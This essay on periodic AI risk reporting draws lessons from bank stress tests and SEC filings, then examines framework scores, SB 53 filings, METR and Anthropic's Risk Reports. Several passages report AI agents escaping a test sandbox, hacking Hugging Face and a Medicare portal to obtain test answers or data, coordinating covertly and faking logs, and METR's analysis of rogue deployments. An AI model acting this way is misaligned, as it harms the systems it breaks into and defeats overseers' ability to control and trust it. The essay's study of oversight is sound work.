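In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results of bank stress tests for two scenarios, one bad and one very bad. Each scenario consisted of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have tested quite different dangers. But the losses in one were almost a fixed multiple of the losses in the other, so the regulators had in effect run the same test at two levels of severity. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in the more severe scenario for every type of loan.

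Investors seem to have learned little from the 2014 results. Glasserman and Tangirala compared each bank's projected losses with the unexpected movement in its share price the next day and found a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be chance. The test was rather imprecise, because the Federal Reserve announced other decisions about the same banks at the same time.

Glasserman and Tangirala say that predictable results are not necessarily bad, since a bank's projected losses should hardly change from one year to the next if its loans hardly change. They also think the tests are useful because they make banks invest in risk analysis, which is the staffing argument again. But they worry about what banks do once they know what to expect. A bank can move its business into whatever the test treats lightly and create risks that are harder to see. As the novelty fades, banks may also press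 regulators to weaken an expensive process.

The study covers only three years of comparisons and 18 banks, and bankers have since complained of the opposite problem. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest banks, cites research suggesting that the results of such tests are inherently volatile and depend heavily on modelling choices. The group has an interest in simpler and more transparent tests, but both findings may be right. A bank's results can stay close to last year's while the regulator keeps the same model, and move sharply when the regulator changes it. A reader would learn little about the bank from a change in its results in either case.

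The proposed remedies would work for other kinds of report too. The easiest is to make the scenarios differ in kind as well as in severity. A developer that tests whether a model can help with a weak pathogen and then with a dangerous one has tested roughly one thing. With similar effort, it could cover more kinds of risk by testing whether the model can help with a pathogen and whether it can hide its activity from monitoring.

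### When companies repeat last year's text

Listed companies have been producing recurring reports for far longer than AI developers. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) examined all the quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed with the SEC from 1995 to 2014, and found that companies typically repeat what they last reported. The average annual report was also more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995, according to the NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*.

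A computer can measure the repetition. One simple method counts the different words that two texts share and divides by all the different words in either:

similarity = (words in both) / (words in either).

The invented sentences "our models cannot disable monitoring" and "our models rarely disable monitoring" share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67. In a 50-page report, the same edit would hardly affect the score, even though the edited sentence would be the most important in the document. Software that marks changes line by line would find the edit at once.

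Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen sorted companies by how much the text of their reports had changed. An investor who bet on the companies whose reports had changed least and against those whose reports had changed most would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the risk of the investments would explain. LeCompte, in *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, gives a range of 0.18% to 0.55% a month, still about 2% to 7% a year, for the main comparison in an earlier draft of the paper. The figure depends on how the researchers measured similarity. Cohen and colleagues found that the changes also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Changes in the section on risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong, were especially informative.

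Share prices did not move when the reports came out, but only later, once the bad news had arrived from another source. So for two decades professional investors, with a great deal of money at stake, mostly failed to compare one year's report with the last. The study can't show that companies changed passages out of candour, since lawyers may have insisted on new wording once trouble was likely, but the motive hardly matters to a reader who wants a warning.

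These results make unchanged text a less reliable sign that reporting has become a ritual. A passage that stays the same for six years can still be useful if the company would change it when something went wrong, because the change would stand out. The filings were useless to most investors because of how those investors read them. A regulator with one analyst could do better by marking every change since the previous quarter and asking the developer to explain each one.

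This would work only as long as developers keep the same wording where nothing has changed. American companies repeat their earlier wording partly because rewriting takes effort and a lawyer must approve each new sentence. A developer could use a language model to reword its whole report in minutes every quarter, whether or not it meant to hide anything, and an important change would be lost among thousands of trivial ones. A rule requiring developers to list substantive changes, with penalties for omissions, would be harder to get around.

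### Harms that leave nothing to count

The mine study worked because mines have many injuries. A similar study of catastrophes would be hopeless, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a reporting duty reduces catastrophes by 13%, and that researchers compare two equally large groups of companies. If n₁ catastrophes happen in the group without the duty and n₂ = 0.87·n₁ in the group with it, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about

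√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need the standard error of the log ratio to be no more than |ln 0.87| / 2.8, or about 0.05. That requires roughly 870 catastrophes in one group and 760 in the other.

Researchers would therefore have to measure something that precedes catastrophes but happens more often. In mining, citations and injuries partly serve this purpose. For an AI developer, the measure might be how often an agent gets around a restriction, or how long staff take to notice. Such measures could mislead researchers, because small accidents and disasters can have different causes. A mine operator can prevent falls and crushed fingers for years and still let methane build up. At an AI developer, a drop in recorded incidents could also mean that newer models are better at hiding them.

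Decisions are easier to observe than near misses, and developers make many of them. A company could choose at random which proposed internal uses need a written explanation before approval, then compare how often staff add a restriction, run another test or drop the plan. If written explanations change 12 decisions in 100 and the ordinary process changes 4, a few hundred proposals would be enough to detect the difference. Regulators could also send detailed questions about a random half of the summaries they receive and check whether the next ones improve, although this would take years because there are so few large developers.

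An experiment of this kind would measure whether the reporting duty changes how much attention developers give to catastrophic risk, but not whether that attention prevents disasters. For a harm that has never happened, people have to argue that attention helps prevent it by reasoning from how the harm would come about.

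## What AI developers' frameworks and filings show

AI developers don't seem to have run such experiments on their own approvals. The evidence about these developers comes from what they publish, what they let outsiders examine and what goes wrong. Much of it is promises in their frontier safety frameworks.

### How researchers scored twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not address, 50% if it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

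The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For Anthropic, the calculation is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%.

That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and the Canadian company Cohere 8%, the lowest. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies probably fell short in large part by choice.

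The totals look low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark from industries with decades of practice. Much judgement went into the scores, so the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Britain's risk register had a similar weakness before Covid-19, when officials kept refining their plans for influenza.

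### A worked example: reports to managers and the board

OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% on the criterion for how a company reports risk to its senior managers and board. OpenAI's staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report for an internal advisory group and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Anthropic's reports go to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who share their decisions with the board and with a separate trust that oversees the company.

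G42 and Amazon scored 50%. G42 promised its executives an internal report on capability tests at least every six months. Amazon promised to tell senior leaders about any test in which a model exceeded a critical threshold. Cohere and xAI scored zero.

If both companies' models stayed below every threshold for a year, G42's executives would still receive at least two reports, while Amazon's might receive none. The companies have the same score, although only G42 promised a recurring report. The criterion gives credit for a clear way to report to senior people, which is useful, but a high score doesn't show that they will receive any reports in such a year.

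Another criterion covers how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, so most had barely committed to regular testing, let alone regular reporting.

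The people who would write or challenge the reports also had little formal standing. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored much higher on board oversight, at 90%, because a board committee can demand reports and the board can reverse management's decisions. If a risk officer's rank matters as much at AI companies as Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggests, these gaps are more worrying than a badly designed report.

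### What a framework can show about attention

A company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. xAI scored 75% for committing to disclose its risks publicly, but it launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. Another company might have an excellent risk team but a framework with few commitments because its lawyers dislike them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, and they did not judge the quality of the promised procedures.

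A developer's framework is weak evidence about staffing and response. It may name a risk officer and require that reports go to the directors, but it can't show how the officer spends the week or whether any director asked a question. It is even weaker evidence about anticipation, which happens in unpublished conversations.

Changes between versions are more informative. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August xAI had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but the third mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". These edits might reflect lessons learned, or the companies might have changed nothing in practice. They had not published enough of their reasoning for an outsider to know. The public justifications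 that SB 53 now requires should make the next round of edits easier to interpret.

SaferAI's previous ratings, from 2024, covered all public documents instead of frameworks alone, so they aren't directly comparable with these scores. The AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is more recent and covers nine companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the index's mid-2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Anthropic dropped its promise when it revised its policy in February 2026, and explained the change at length.

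### When the leading developers publish

The five best-known American developers differ less in whether they publish risk information than in what prompts them to do it.

| Developer | What its 2025 framework promised to publish | Score for public disclosure | When it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summaries of its evaluations | 75% | At releases, and in periodic Risk Reports since 2026 |
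| OpenAI | Test results and reasons for "major deployments" | 75% | At releases |
| xAI | Its main risks and evaluation results | 75% | At releases, though not at Grok 4's launch |
| Meta | Model documentation, such as model cards | 50% | At releases |
| Google DeepMind | No commitment to publish risk assessments | 25% | At releases, in practice |

Anthropic seems to be the only one of the five to publish risk reports at intervals. The scores predate SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish reports when they release a model, as was already customary.

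Detailed promises have also become a legal risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research once a model's cybersecurity risk was high. The group said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026). In September the group also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

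These are a critic's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The group could make them only because OpenAI had written commitments specific enough to violate. Cohere's framework, with its 8%, contains far less that a watchdog could accuse the company of violating.

### What developers disclose about internal use

Developers generally use a new model themselves before customers can. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April.

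A quarterly schedule can miss a period that short. If a company starts using a model at a random point in a 13-week cycle, the chance that a reporting deadline falls within the next six weeks is 6/13, or about 46%. More often than not, the company will announce the model before the next quarterly summary is due.

Partly for this reason, Delaney and colleagues treat the quarterly report as a "backstop". Their guide, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has developers ask three questions:

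1. Does an internal system pose more risk than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards?
2. Has anything undermined the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe? If so, the company should send the regulator an update within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company should send one anyway.

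The reports would cover models that misbehave on their own initiative and employees who misuse or steal models. For each danger, the author would assess means, motive and opportunity. A company could argue, for instance, that its model is too weak to escape monitoring (means), shows no inclination to try (motive) or lacks the necessary access (opportunity). Arguments about means are the most likely to become outdated, because models keep improving. An author who has relied on them for a year should have to explain why they still hold.

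Under the guide, a quarterly report may closely resemble the previous one if little has changed. It should still include new figures on access, security incidents and usage, along with the best counterarguments to its conclusions. A company that leaves out a kind of evidence should also explain why. This explanation would serve much the same purpose as a nil return, because readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

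*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Several have numerical answers, such as how long agents usually run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% to 75% to 60% over three quarters, each drop might seem minor to the staff involved, as the Soviet navy's growing presence in the Mediterranean did to analysts. But a reader with all three figures would see the trend.

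Companies' current disclosures are much patchier. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that researchers used its Codex coding agent to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally", and that staff became about four times as productive with it on average. The companies chose which facts to release, so nobody can compare them across companies or from one quarter to the next.

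The proposals differ on which models count. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems riskier than anything the company has released. Charnock and colleagues include public models if the company uses them for sensitive work, such as training their successors. The wider definition would produce more paperwork, but it seems to fit the danger better, because a company can raise the risk from an ordinary public model by giving it more access.

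Both papers find that the laws leave these choices to developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the EU's Code doesn't specify what a company should disclose about its internal deployments.

### The first year of SB 53 filings

A large developer on SB 53's standard schedule should have sent California three quarterly summaries by early December 2026 if it had assessed the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't tell which companies sent summaries, or whether any chose a different schedule, because the filing page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) names no filers.

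Legislators seem to know little more. On 10 August, after two quarters, the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on AI incidents. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her remark suggests that filing had given the legislature no assurance, but she was talking about the whole law, so it doesn't show that companies had failed to file.

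The state's first yearly overview will cover only incidents, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that even those will be anonymised and aggregated. The public will therefore have little way to tell whether large developers send in reports each quarter, or how careful those reports are. Publishing the number of developers that file each quarter would partly answer this without revealing anyone's secrets.

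Scrutiny of compliance has so far relied on other sources. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's public promises with its public documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into a hack by OpenAI's agents after the companies involved disclosed it. The advocacy group ARI had expected something like this. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

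*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 that Ziosi wrote with a dozen colleagues, is more hopeful. It describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving the state power to check their claims. It also concedes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and get enough information about serious incidents. One contributor, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office now employs at least one specialist who could read the summaries critically.

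### OpenAI's incidents and the calendar

OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in 2026 that allow a rough test of what a quarterly report would have added. In the best known, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack.

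Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test some days later. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. As KQED explains, SB 53's incident rules focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm and exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

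Another incident took longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Australian officials may have lost time too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

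A quarterly report would have been a poor way to warn Australia. The average time between an incident and the next quarterly deadline is about six and a half weeks, whereas California's incident rule allows 15 days from discovery. The Medicare breach happened to occur 12 days before the end of a calendar quarter, so a report due on 30 June could have included it promptly if OpenAI had noticed it by then. But that report would have gone to a California disaster agency rather than the Australian government. Australia needed a report triggered by the incident, with a lower threshold and a duty to tell the victim.

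A recurring deadline is more useful when several incidents look minor on their own. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. That same month, its agents hijacked a German website, which became public only when Reuters reported it months later. If staff knew of these events, a report due at the end of June with a section on unauthorised actions by agents would have covered them together. Its author would then have had to explain why the company should keep running hacking tests with the filters off. Gathering the incidents in this way could plausibly have led someone to tighten the isolated environment before Hugging Face noticed anything in July.

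SB 53 already imposed a similar duty, and one quarter ended on 30 June. OpenAI may have sent a summary that described the events of May, sent one that omitted them, or chosen another schedule. It could also argue that a safety test isn't "internal use", or that hijacking a website has little to do with catastrophe. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what it did. If a candid summary did reach the state in time, it evidently did not prevent the attack or its consequences.

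Delaney and colleagues' guide would have treated these incidents differently. It sets a deliberately low threshold for reporting misbehaviour, even if no harm results, and would require a new safety argument after a serious unforeseen incident, without waiting for the quarter to end. Public embarrassment, rather than a deadline, led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made this request in August, having once opposed the law.

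These incidents don't show that OpenAI is the most careless developer. When KQED wrote about the hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and they had the two highest framework scores. Meta disclosed an incident later. Companies that write more down may tell the public more, so counting disclosed incidents could easily penalise companies for being open.

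### An outside body's report on four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried a different arrangement, in which an outsider writes the recurring report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, let it decide which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a public report that the companies could not veto.

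METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

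The Hugging Face attack gave that warning some support, since hundreds of agents coordinated without permission and faked parts of their activity logs. A report can be roughly right about a danger without making anyone responsible for acting on it. OpenAI had taken part in METR's exercise only months before the attack, and answering METR's questions must have made some of its staff gather information, but that evidently didn't lead the company to secure its test environment well enough.

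METR's arrangement has an advantage over California's summaries because readers can see the conclusions and who drew them. It also covers companies rather than individual models, so it doesn't depend on a launch. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR acknowledges the limits this imposed. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment.

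Because companies can leave silently, outsiders can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. If companies with alarming results are more likely to leave, the results from those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

Investigations prompted by events can have similar limits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study what its agents had done, but only from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". The answer would have been the best available evidence on whether anyone at OpenAI was paying attention in May.

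METR tentatively planned to repeat its cross-company assessment in late 2026. This would partly solve the problem of companies dropping out unannounced, because readers of the second edition would notice if one of the first four was missing.

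## A series of reports followed over time: Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic is the only leading developer whose successive reports readers can already compare. It published a pilot report on catastrophic risk in October 2025, two more reports in February 2026 and a fourth in August. It published these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and not because a law required periodic public reports.

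Anthropic volunteered to write these reports and presumably employs people who want to write them, so its record is weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would treat a legal duty. The company also makes its own rules, and it issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But the failures in the series are more informative, because unwilling authors would probably also miss the problems that willing authors missed.

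### A pilot and two February reports

Anthropic's staff wrote the first report as practice for duties they expected to have later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own initiative and substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees and METR reviewed the report. METR received drafts with and without the redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) asked its reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. It also let technical employees read the redacted passages, so a fair number of people could have noticed if the public version was misleading.

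The pilot was somewhat out of date when it appeared. The main draft was finished on 20 August and published, with some edits, on 28 October, 69 days later. A developer that releases a model every two months would have replaced its best one in that time.

The first of the February reports was an event report. Anthropic wrote it to comply with its own policy, covered sabotage by a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and planned to publish it shortly after the launch. The other report, which accompanied a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February, was the company's first periodic Risk Report. It considered all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff could use, and four dangers:

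- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help with making new kinds;
- misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access pursues aims its developer did not intend;
- automated research, where AI greatly speeds up work in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

### What Karnofsky saw from inside

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Its staff then wrote a report explaining to the board and the public why they believed the protections met the company's standard. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the report and led the drafting of the new policy, said when the policy came out that he had found the exercise helpful. The staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, and he said that putting it in one place showed them more clearly where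 the biggest weaknesses were and what their argument depended on most.

The report also came up later, when staff regularly had to decide whether to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked. According to Karnofsky, people in these discussions often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk, though it didn't rule out any particular one.

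This is unusually direct testimony that a report can lead a developer to gather facts and its staff to anticipate questions. But Karnofsky had an interest in the new policy. He had pushed for it for about a year, co-wrote the October pilot, and was arguing that periodic reports could do more good than the stricter promises they replaced. He gave no example of an exemption that staff refused because of the report. Those who wrote the report also did not notice a large gap in those same filters, which Anthropic disclosed only in August 2026.

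Karnofsky's warnings about the old policy are less flattering to the company. Under that policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain capability thresholds, it would have needed security it could not achieve in time, and so would have had to pause development. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he could hardly be sure, since people under such pressure often can't tell how much it has affected them. The experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed give reason to expect some distortion, because the people assessing the models knew which answer everybody hoped for.

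He also warned that burdensome requirements fall mostly on safety-minded employees, who might otherwise do something more useful, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but not its purpose. Anthropic had already had a similar problem. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company extended one of the intervals that triggered a comprehensive assessment from three to six months of model improvements. The shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. California's default interval for internal-use summaries is also three months. A summary takes much less work than a full round of tests, but a developer that repeated its tests for every summary could easily have the same problem.

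Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for an unwelcome answer. The new policy dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally, so a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk. He conceded that nothing in the text stops a company from publishing perfunctory reports, but he hoped that outsiders would compare companies' reports and put pressure on the worst. This comparison requires at least one other company to publish reports.

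### The rules for a Risk Report

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic has released a model. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model available to the public on that date. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has decided could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

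Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The nuclear laboratories had a similar arrangement, with yearly letters and immediate notice of anything urgent.

The policy also makes the authors look back. They must discuss:

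- noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed from what the previous report described, even temporarily;
- decisions since that report to start using riskier models internally, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable;
- changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, and any goals the company missed.

An author who will have to list departures in six months has a good reason to describe the safeguards accurately now. The requirement also makes it harder to leave an outdated paragraph in place, because someone has to check what has changed.

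Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide how it should affect development and deployment. They promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. By contrast, Boeing's directors received whatever their chief executive chose to tell them after the first 737 MAX crash.

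The board and the trust normally receive a report after managers have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

Anthropic may redact the public version of a report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose each redaction and try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the complete text. Until July, Anthropic had committed to giving it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. The change protects secrets as the company grows, but it also means fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

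External review is compulsory only when Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version is also too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Karnofsky said the requirement applies so late partly because it was difficult to find organisations that were both competent and impartial, and that Anthropic would seek reviews voluntarily in the meantime.

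About once a year, the company also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the conclusions were right, so it is open to Michael Power's criticism of audits.

### What changed between February and August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. It used all of the 30 days the policy allows between the coverage date and publication, and nearly all of the six-month reporting cycle. This timing suggests that such reports take a lot of work and that a three-month cycle would have been difficult.

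In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who had been sceptical of periodic reports, admitted to having been wrong. Mowshowitz found almost all of Anthropic's 186-page report meaningfully new compared with the previous one, and some of its disclosures alarming. The praise was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which an outside reader can't check.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed this to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it was less certain of them. Senior people had argued on both sides.

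A careful author would behave roughly like this, and the episode fits Karnofsky's prediction that reports become more honest when an unwelcome conclusion carries no automatic penalty. But the lack of a penalty also meant that Anthropic could raise its own estimate of the risk without having to change what it was doing, whereas banks had to change their legal structure and funding within months when regulators rejected their living wills.

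*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, said that two of the four ratings had risen, neither above "low". It said the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests, which could no longer measure improvement. METR's review of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low", so the accounts don't quite agree on whether this rating changed.

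The August report also covered a model that Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plans to release. The Next Web describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the other main model in the report, and notes that it had not been through the full set of tests that precede a release. Anthropic was not going to publish a system card for Model 2 because it was not launching the model, so a reporting duty tied only to launches would have left the public unaware that it existed.

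Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between the two reports, which makes them harder to compare. In May, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons changed from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models could well have met the old one.

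Silicon Valley Bank similarly made a breach disappear for a while by changing how it measured breaches. Anthropic was much more open about its change, explaining that the revision tracked the danger better and recording it in a public changelog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the updated thresholds in its introduction. The new definition may also be more sensible, but readers would have learned more if the report had stated its conclusion under both the old and new definitions.

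Anthropic gave an instance of the AI model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model described the section on misalignment as candid and largely faithful. It also found one part more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to address them fully. A model's review of risks from similar models is a poor substitute for an independent review, as Mythos 5 acknowledged. But the exercise showed that searching the company's internal records for omissions is now quick enough to do for every report.

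### Eleven months without filters

The most serious disclosure in August was that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these protections, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them inadequately. The fault also kept suspicious conversations out of the company's normal review.

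Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, leaving 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends heavily on the model's search, because nobody read the conversations it did not flag.

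The February report, published while the gap was open, rated this danger "very low" because, as Anthropic later wrote, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised that rating to "low". The safeguards report that Karnofsky found so helpful had the same blind spot, since it covered these protections and dated from the time the gap opened. It drew on information from many teams, but was limited to the areas someone had thought to ask about.

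The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip reached the company in April 2026, but it concerned a separate incident, in which a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. Both problems involved the same platforms and ended in the same month, so the investigation of one may have led to the other, though this is only a guess.

Anthropic had closed the gap about four months before it published the August report, so there is also no good reason to credit the reporting cycle with the discovery. The report's contribution was to disclose the gap to the public and correct the earlier rating, and the policy's rule about departures from past descriptions gave Anthropic a reason to do so. Anthropic also concluded that it probably had similar problems it didn't know about, which would be useful to anyone deciding how far to trust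 the next report.

Anthropic did find a different problem in August 2026, while staff were assembling files to share with an outside reader, METR. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

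This clearly shows how preparing evidence for someone else can turn up facts that the author's own search missed. It is weaker evidence for reporting on a fixed schedule, because the July incidents prompted the work, rather than a deadline.

### Where METR agreed and where it did not

METR published four reviews of these reports in 2026. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk every time, though usually for different reasons from the company's.

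| Review | Subject | Days after the report | View of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | Very low but not negligible | Tests may miss misbehaviour |
| 8 May | Automated research, February report | 73 | Very low | Evidence in the report was inadequate |
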